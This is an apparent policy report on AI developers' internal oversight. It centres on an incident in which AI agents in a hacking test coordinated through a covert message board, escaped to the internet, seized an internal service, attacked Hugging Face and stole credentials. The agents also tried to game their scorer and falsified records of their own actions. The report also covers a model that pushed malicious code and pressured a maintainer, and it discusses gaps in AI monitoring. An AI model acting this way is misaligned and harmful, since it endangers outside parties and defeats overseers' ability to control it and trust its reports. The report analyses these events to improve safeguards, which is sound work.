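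OpenAI also uses automated monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report, states that before the attack these monitors covered many of its main training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal coding agents' work. The monitors did not run on the tests in which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

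The incident's clearest lesson for readiness reports is that OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it monitored most of its internal coding agents while leaving out a much more dangerous activity. Suppose Larkfield monitors 90% of its internal sessions, and the other 10% are hacking tests with safeguards turned off. If a test session is 50 times as likely to go badly wrong as a monitored one, the tests will produce about 85% of the serious failures.

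### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's August documents describe three occasions before the attack when staff saw that something was wrong. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another on what OpenAI calls a message board. Some had also reached the internet without permission.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
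| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and recognized the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
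| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI noticed | Nothing |
| July 17 | Staff learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

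Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Each time, though, someone at OpenAI had seen at least part of the problem. On July 17, the company was still asking about the break-in as a possible victim of it.

OpenAI's first public account, in July, was less complete. It said the company's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Staff did discover the activity inside OpenAI's own systems, but only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI also wrote that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own servers, so a careful reader could work out the order of events. OpenAI did not mention the three earlier warnings in the post, but it called its findings preliminary and disclosed the warnings itself five weeks later.

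Almost all of this timeline comes from OpenAI. A company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, so those admissions are fairly credible, though they may be incomplete.

### Why did nobody stop the tests?

By June 27, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about it or understand its importance. Hierarchical filtering and structural secrecy could explain this equally well. If the cause was structural secrecy, the team that saw the message board in May may not have known who needed to hear about it, and nobody may have been responsible for connecting its observation with the June alert. An investigator would need to know who told whom to tell these explanations apart, and OpenAI's documents do not include that information.

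OpenAI accepts that poor escalation contributed. In its August technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It took slightly more blame in its August post, where it wrote that they "should have".

The events of early July are better evidence of false confidence. After responders found a serious breach, fixed the weaknesses behind it and rebuilt the service, OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. A repair is good evidence that a known weakness is gone, but not that there are no others. The leaders also didn't know that the agents had been sharing what they learned, which made the agents more likely to find another way out. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox before the attack, but those tests evidently missed the flaws that the agents later found.

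The series of warnings seems to closely resemble NASA's gradual acceptance of burned O-rings, but the technical report doesn't explain why on-call staff let the run continue on June 27. They may have grown used to agents misbehaving, or they may have thought that suspicious network activity was expected in a hacking test. The second explanation would be a mistake about one alert rather than a slow decline in standards.

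There is no evidence either way on whether career incentives played a part. Researchers lose time when they stop a test, and may look foolish if they stop one needlessly, but OpenAI's documents do not discuss whether such concerns affected anyone's decision.

### Would the safeguards on OpenAI's products have helped?

In both August documents, OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the agents' behavior. Some of its evidence for this is much better than the rest.

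OpenAI's weakest claim is that its filters for blocking dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the models' responses in ExploitGym as unsafe. Hacking is the assigned task in ExploitGym, so a filter that flags hacking would flag work on that task as well as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI turns these filters off for this test because they would interfere with it.

After the attack, OpenAI also built a test to measure how often models break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, giving models the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product could cut the rate to less than 1% of its previous level. About 700 agents joined the attack, so a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, though the true number could have been zero or much higher because the agents recruited one another. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged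 most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

According to OpenAI, the current version of its reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI also writes that, for its investigation, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behavior seen in this incident. If the current version includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one. A fairer test would use an incident that its developers had not studied.

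An earlier alert might not have stopped the attack either. Staff received an alert on June 27, correctly traced it to the test and let the test run. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That could help a lot if responders don't dismiss real warnings as normal behavior for a hacking test. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026), outside researchers reported in October that the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents had gaps, and OpenAI has reported fixes that the researchers have not checked.

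### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the persistent internal model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public.

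OpenAI first wrote, in July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR found that most seemed to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's August post also describes agents trying to work out how to satisfy the scorer. Keeping the solutions offline would remove the motive OpenAI first described, but an agent that wants to trick the scorer would still have a reason to break out.

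METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in more than 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the cases it saw were small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI, however, states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but the disagreement should be resolved because a monitor that reads a false record can miss what an agent did.

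The investigation had severe limits, and METR describes them frankly:

- Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.
- OpenAI limited the period to June 26 to July 13, and virtually all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigators could therefore say little about the June warning and nothing about the one in May.
- They could not query the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, though OpenAI supplied more data when they asked.
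- The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, as writing that the investigation team's understanding "shifted greatly" during its last visit, when it received a much more complete dataset. If OpenAI had not invited the team back, METR would have published a different and probably worse account.

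OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions.

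Jackson and Ford object that the company with the most to lose chose the investigators and decided what they saw, though they give OpenAI credit for inviting anyone. The investigation's limited scope was a bigger problem for judging whether OpenAI's stated safeguards worked. Greenblatt (2026) confirms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team did not assess whether the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, or how good its planned fixes were. The team also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. METR's work therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of who at OpenAI knew what or its claim about its product safeguards.

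### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, alleging among other things that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company gave assurances that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", but broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

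To prove this allegation of overstatement, the state would need two kinds of evidence. One is the dates and exact wording of the assurances, which the complaint's introduction paraphrases but doesn't quote. The wording matters because a statement that OpenAI monitored every test would have been false, while a statement that it used sandboxes and monitored many of its agents could have been true but misleading.

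The other is evidence of what OpenAI knew. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is very different from missing one, and OpenAI's own timeline could support either description. The June 27 responders recognized the message board, but the leaders in July apparently did not know about it. A company can also make a public statement sincerely even when some of its staff could have corrected it.

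The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI has made 27 of these incidents public, about a third. How serious the omission is depends on what counts as losing control. Leaving out trivial incidents would be reasonable, but any that resembled what staff saw in late May were near misses that other developers could have learned from. The state says it cannot tell which kind they were because OpenAI refused to provide details. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

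The suit relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits those practices produced. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and complying with an order to change its testing might cost OpenAI far more.

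*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Pusateri may well be right that other labs face the same challenge, but OpenAI's assurances could still be inaccurate. His account of working constructively with the office contradicts the state's claim that OpenAI obstructed its investigation, and the subpoenas and OpenAI's answers to them should show who is right.

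### Incidents involving Anthropic's models

Some evidence supports Pusateri's claim that other developers face the same challenge. METR notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. In April, according to KQED, an early Mythos model from Anthropic escaped from an isolated system and messaged the researcher who had dared it to try. The escape itself was not disobedient, since the researcher had asked for it, but it gave developers three months' warning that a strong model might escape a system its designers considered isolated.

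Jackson and Ford point out that Anthropic also had security incidents. The 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access suggest that Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's, believed their tests were more isolated than they were. Whether Anthropic also overstated that isolation depends on what it had told others about the tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a different kind of incident in July. The institute reported in October that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the incident did not test whether those safeguards work.

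The incident bears on Anthropic's statement in June that Mythos 5 had a low rate of misaligned behavior. One incident can't refute that statement, because even rare behavior will occur if a model runs often enough. If one session in 100,000 led to an attack on a stranger, a million sessions would produce about ten attacks. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. A model with a low average rate of misaligned behavior can still behave badly in particular circumstances, such as a difficult hacking test.

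OpenAI's agents showed the same unevenness. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

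## What can an AI developer change inside the company?

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who visits once a year can't fix a problem like that, because a warning has to reach someone with the power to act within days. Other industries have tried many ways of getting bad news to senior leaders, with mixed results. There is still little evidence from AI companies.

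### Assessors who answer to the board

Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so an executive who wants to launch an AI model can largely decide what they hear. Many listed companies, especially banks, guard against this with the *three lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains. The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks. The second is specialists, such as a security team, who help and challenge the first. The third is *internal audit*, a team that checks whether everyone else's risk management works. In the version the IIA used until July 2026, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the team's plan and can meet its head without managers present.

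An AI developer's safety team usually belongs to the second line. The team helps design safeguards, and the IIA considers such teams "never fully independent from management". The IIA also wants auditors not to judge work they recently ran. Its *Statements of Position*, updated in July 2026, still call for special precautions when the head of audit takes on such work.

Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests how AI companies could divide risk management roles, and his *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains what internal auditors would add. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. Auditors could ask why the company ran some tests and skipped others, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that suit the company. They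 could also interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in earnest or only completes the formalities. Schuett found no public sign that any leading developer had an internal audit team.

Two years later Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, still found little evidence of checks on company-wide governance or on compliance with safety frameworks. They note that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss most releases. They suggest checking different things at different frequencies. Tests of a model's behavior go out of date quickly and take a lot of resources to repeat, while the rules on who can overrule a safety committee change slowly and take few resources to examine.

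Studies of internal audit in other industries suggest that changing whom internal auditors report to achieves little by itself. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues surveyed 189 chief auditors at large US companies for *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016). They found that auditors improved financial reporting only if they were both competent and independent. For example, an auditor who spots 90% of faults but dares to report only a tenth of them would disclose just 9%. In earlier research, 96% of chief auditors agreed that they reported to the board's audit committee, so the formal reporting line hardly distinguishes one company from another.

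Reporting to the board can backfire. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced auditors, who rated fraud risk lower when reporting to the audit committee than when reporting to management, because taking bad news to directors felt more threatening. *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) found among 79 auditors that the reporting line made no significant difference to risk ratings unless the company used internal audit to train future managers. In that case, auditors who reported to executives leaned towards what the executives wanted. Larkfield should therefore not staff its audit team with people who hope to move to a product job soon, and its directors need to treat an unwelcome finding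 as good work.

Executives also pressure auditors directly. In a survey of about 500 North American heads of audit, nearly 55% said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area, according to Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). In a later worldwide survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals, 23% said they had been told to suppress or change a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer. If Larkfield's auditor gives in to such pressure, the company may be worse off than with no auditor, because the directors will be less watchful.

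### Results that a reader can dispute

A director who sees only a green status square has nothing specific to question. If the report says "The monitor caught 62 of 100 planted sessions," the director can ask about the other 38. Raw results with denominators also make it harder for the company to rely on a convenient definition, because the reader can see what it counted.

People can agree on a word for risk and still mean very different odds by it. In 1951, CIA analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they meant, the answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Similarly, a board that reads "very low" in a risk report doesn't know what odds the report's writers had in mind.

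Larkfield should also fix its pass marks before testing, so that nobody can choose them to fit the results. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government and published before 2000, the treatment improved the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, the treatment improved it in only two of 25. This drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously picked whichever outcome looked best, though other things changed too, and later treatments may have had less room to improve on existing care.

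Registration works poorly if nobody compares the plan with the report. A team at Oxford compared the two for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies in 58. Larkfield could have its internal auditor make this comparison.

A developer can also set pass marks so low that every model passes. It will sometimes have good reason to change a mark, because tests for last year's models may be useless now. Larkfield could allow changes but require the report to include the result under both the old and new marks.

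### Drills and planted faults

A planted fault can expose a broken dashboard that everyone at Larkfield trusts, a problem that better reporting won't solve. Larkfield could put harmful sessions into live traffic, or send its on-call staff a fake alert about an escaped agent at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. It should check whether the software raises an alarm and measure how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the model.

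OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts would be a good candidate for a drill. Staff let a hacking test run after the June alert, so the drill should plant an alert that looks like normal behavior for such a test, since an obvious alarm would be too easy.

A company can plant faults to find out whether its checks are weak. In the 1990s, editors of the BMJ, a medical journal, inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to expert reviewers. On average the reviewers commented on two, and 16% of them commented on none. In a similar test in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

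Planted attacks may also keep staff alert. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, people missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. Real attacks are rare, so staff who never see a planted one are probably more likely to miss a real one.

A test with few planted sessions can overstate how well a monitor works. With ten plants, a monitor that catches 60% of harmful sessions will catch at least eight about one time in six, so the test could pass it as an 80% monitor. With 100 plants, the same monitor would almost never catch 80.

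The hard part of running a drill is keeping it secret. Airport screeners may have anticipated some covert tests, and AI models sometimes recognize tests too. At Larkfield, only two or three people should know about a drill beforehand, and none of them should manage the team being tested. If drills are frequent, staff may also mistake a real emergency for another drill. Larkfield can reduce that risk by having staff carry out the full response every time and telling them only afterwards that it was a drill.

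### Reporting near misses without fear

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national program for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.

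Reporting also protects pilots from some penalties. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports the event to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license, though it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the past five years.

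NASA has received well over a million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. It uses the reports to warn airlines and airports about hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings. The system has clearly persuaded people to report, but no one knows how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The number of reports also isn't a measure of how common a problem is, since some pilots file mainly to protect themselves.

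The rule would reduce what the Larkfield engineer loses by admitting a fault. She would keep her bonus if she accidentally left an agent unmonitored overnight and reported it within ten days, but the rule would not protect her if she switched the monitor off on purpose.

Anonymity is harder to provide inside one company. Thousands of pilots fly the same route, but only three people may have run a given experiment, so removing names does little to hide who reported a problem. A pool that collects reports from several developers would hide this better. It would also spread warnings between companies, which United's program did not do. The pool would need an operator that doesn't compete with the developers or punish them.

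### Objections that require an answer

Thiokol's engineers opposed the Challenger launch, but the officials who approved it never heard about the objection. Barkett and colleagues propose that developers record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. At Larkfield, an engineer could file an objection to a release, the manager responsible would have five days to reply, and both documents would go directly to the board's safety committee, unedited.

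The US State Department has had a similar arrangement, the Dissent Channel, since 1971. Diplomats can use it to send a disagreement past their superiors to the secretary of state's policy staff, who normally owe them a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, which it did about a month later. The warning reached the secretary of state, but the evacuation was still chaotic. Letting staff send written objections past their superiors can keep warnings from being filtered out, but it can't ensure that leaders respond well.

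Replies can also become a formality. If Larkfield's managers answered every objection with "risk noted and accepted", engineers would stop writing objections. Managers should have to state what evidence would change their minds, and the board should see how many objections changed a decision. If none of 40 did in two years, either the objections were weak or nobody was seriously considering them, and the auditor could read a sample to find out which.

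Raising an objection takes courage, even when there is a form for it. Kroll and colleagues want organizations to reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. Barkett and colleagues suggest a *pre-mortem*, in which a team imagines before a release that the release has ended in disaster and writes down the decisions that led there. Because the whole team is asked to describe what went wrong, nobody has to volunteer bad news. Barkett and colleagues haven't tested whether pre-mortems or their procedure for objections lead to better decisions.

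### Requirements that people can meet

An AI developer could easily overload its staff before a release, as the US Army overloaded its units with mandatory training. Suppose Larkfield requires 60 safety checks of four hours each, but its engineers have only 160 hours, enough for 40 checks. If they tick all 60 on the form, at least 20 of the ticks are false or careless, and a reader can't tell which.

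Hospitals provide some evidence that short lists work better. In a project that began in 2004, intensive care units in Michigan focused on five practices to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins. Within 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The project also trained staff and gave them feedback, and it had no comparison group, so only part of the fall can be attributed to the short list. Hospitals in Ontario had to report whether they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation, but a later study found no significant fall in deaths.

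Cutting requirements can become an excuse to drop the inconvenient ones, so Larkfield could ask the auditor to approve each cut. A check that has found nothing for two years may be worthless, or it may be there to catch a rare problem. Larkfield could also ask the auditor to plant a fault that the check ought to find before calling it useless.

### Forecasts that someone scores

Schuett suggests that internal auditors use early test results to predict later ones, so that leaders learn how far to trust the tests. Larkfield could extend this to everyone involved in a release. Before each test, engineers and managers would privately write down how likely they think a safeguard is to pass. Keeping the predictions private would also stop people from copying the boss's opinion.

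A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the safeguard passes, 0 if it fails). A lower score is better. Suppose an engineer believes a filter has a 60% chance of passing. If she writes 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she writes 95% to please her manager, it rises to about 0.36. She does best by writing what she believes, provided her score matters more to her than the manager's approval.

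Over time, the scores form a record that a board can use. If the safety team gives each of 20 safeguards a 95% chance of passing and five fail, the team was almost certainly overconfident. If the tests were independent and the forecasts accurate, five or more safeguards would fail only about once in 400 times. The board could then put less weight on the team's next 95% forecast.

At Siemens in Austria in the 1990s, employees traded in a small internal market on whether a software project would finish on time. The market predicted a delay while the official planning tools still showed the team could meet its deadline, and the project was late. This is only one case, but it suggests that employees may reveal what they know when they are rewarded for accuracy. Other incentives can still distort such forecasts, as capital requirements did at the German banks.

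Nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe in time to learn from it, so Larkfield has to forecast events whose outcomes will be known within weeks, such as whether an outside tester will get past a filter in the month after release. NASA had forecasts like this, including Thiokol's supposed maximum for O-ring damage, but didn't treat them as forecasts. When a ring exceeded that maximum, recording the result as a failed forecast might have prompted someone to ask what else the calculation had missed.

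### A readiness report, rewritten

Suppose Larkfield's managers send the board this report before a release: "All twelve safeguards are in place. We recommend release." The managers may believe it, since each safeguard exists and is switched on. But the directors can only agree or express general unease, whereas they could challenge a report that began with the results.

| Safeguard | Pass mark, fixed six weeks earlier | Result | Still unknown |
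| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor: coverage | Reads 95% of all sessions | Fail: reads 5.88 million of 10 million a day (59%), including none of the 4 million internal agent sessions | What the internal agents do |
| Monitor: detection | Staff act on 80 of 100 planted customer sessions within an hour | Fail: 62 of 100; the true rate is probably between 52% and 71% | Detection in languages other than English |
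| Weapons filter | No skilled tester gets past it in 20 hours | Pass: none of five testers did | Up to 45% of such testers might succeed, given so small a test |
| Emergency shutdown | 15 minutes in an unannounced drill | Fail: 11 minutes on a Tuesday, 48 on a Sunday night | Whether it works during a network failure |
| Nine other safeguards | Listed separately | Seven passed; nobody tested two | Whether those two work |

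The rest would fit on a second page:

- **Overall detection.** If harmful sessions are spread evenly between customers and internal agents, Larkfield catches about 37% of them.
- **Forecast.** The safety team puts the chance that an outsider gets past the weapons filter within a month at 30%. On its last 20 forecasts, it was too optimistic.
- **Open objection.** An engineer objects to releasing agents that work overnight while nobody monitors internal sessions. The head of product replies that the monitor will cover them in eight weeks and that a delay would lose two customers.
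- **Auditor's comment.** The auditor confirmed the drill times from the logs but has not checked the monitor's coverage.
- **Recommendation.** Managers want to release the model to customers now and keep overnight agents switched off until the monitor covers internal sessions.

A director who knows nothing about machine learning can now ask why managers recommend release after three failed tests, or who will be on call on Sundays. She could also insist on testing the two remaining safeguards, or ask for more than five testers. The board might still approve the release, and that might be the right decision. If it does, it should record which failed tests it accepted and why, so that nobody can later describe them as passes.

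Managers can game this form too, by choosing planted flaws that are easy to find or by listing the failed tests after 30 pages of successes. The auditor therefore needs to help choose the tests and should write the comment without management's edits.

### What developers have adopted

Anthropic has a written policy for employees who suspect the company is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. In early 2026, Anthropic added more ways to report and a route for informal questions. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software and that some research partners seem to have access too. It adds that the policy does not cover every kind of misconduct.

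Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of its directors. Since April the trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. GovAI notes that both the board and the trust must approve a risk report if part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add little to existing risk.

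Some of Anthropic's other practices resemble planted faults and scored forecasts. One team's job is to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to publishing safety goals and publicly grading its own progress. One goal is for its internal testers to find more ways past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays for finding them. This goal is useful because the outsiders provide a benchmark, although the company still does the grading.

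In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His independence from the company is unusual, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company.

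The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

In the fall OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and another had helped lead the work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allow. They also deny being the source of a press leak. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence against leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

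The letter is one side's account, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. But even justified dismissals can silence the remaining staff if they can't tell what the offense was. An engineer who wonders whether she could be fired for talking to an outside evaluator will probably talk less. Clear written rules on what staff may share, and with whom, would help whether or not the letter is accurate.

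No outsider seems to have published a test of whether either company's internal channels carry bad news to the top. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. A reporting channel needs a different test. With the board's permission, an outsider could ask an employee to file a realistic but invented concern, then record who saw it, how long it took to reach a director and how it had changed by then.

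### Delay and legal risk

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks an internal auditor might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the methods. Such a delay matters a lot to a developer racing its competitors. Suppose each day of delay costs Larkfield $5 million. A two-week audit then costs $70 million, which is worth paying if a serious accident would cost the company $10 billion and the audit cuts the chance of one by at least 0.7 percentage points. This calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so it understates the value of audits. Rushing can also cost a company money. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023.

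Larkfield can avoid some of the delay by starting the audit early. Auditors can check the shutdown procedure or the incident records months before a model is ready, so only the tests of the finished model have to wait.

Legal exposure is harder to reduce. The board report above would help anyone suing Larkfield after an accident, because it proves that the directors knew the monitor missed more than a third of the planted sessions. Admitting weak financial controls seems to have hurt some companies in a similar way, and a cautious lawyer might advise Larkfield's staff to raise problems by phone. That would protect the company in court but deprive its auditor of the records it needs.

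Sending the report through the legal department might keep it confidential, but it would also keep it from many of the engineers who could fix the faults. Larkfield would do better to record what it did about each problem. A document showing that the board knew about a fault is a good defense if it also shows that the board delayed the release, but it is rightly damaging if it shows that the board did nothing.

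## When does an outside audit correct a report, and when does it repeat it?

Larkfield's directors could hire an outside firm to check what the managers tell them. Like an internal auditor, the firm could correct a false report or give in and sign it. The best evidence on what makes the difference comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed auditors' terms of work and then had the auditors' measurements repeated.

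### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors. The auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and send the results to the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could be barred from auditing.

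But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 ($800) to carry out. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

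- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings. This is a *back-check*, an unannounced repeat of an auditor's measurement, used to test the auditor.
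- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules. They found that 56% of readings were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported that 85% were. The auditors had falsely reported compliance for about 29% of all readings, or roughly a third of those they called compliant.

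Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. Auditors reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, but the back-checks found levels in that range at only 19%.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Only about one in 12 "compliant" readings was wrong. Lack of skill can't explain the false reports under the old rules, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules.

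The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the regulator was likely to act on the results.

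### Which change made the auditors honest?

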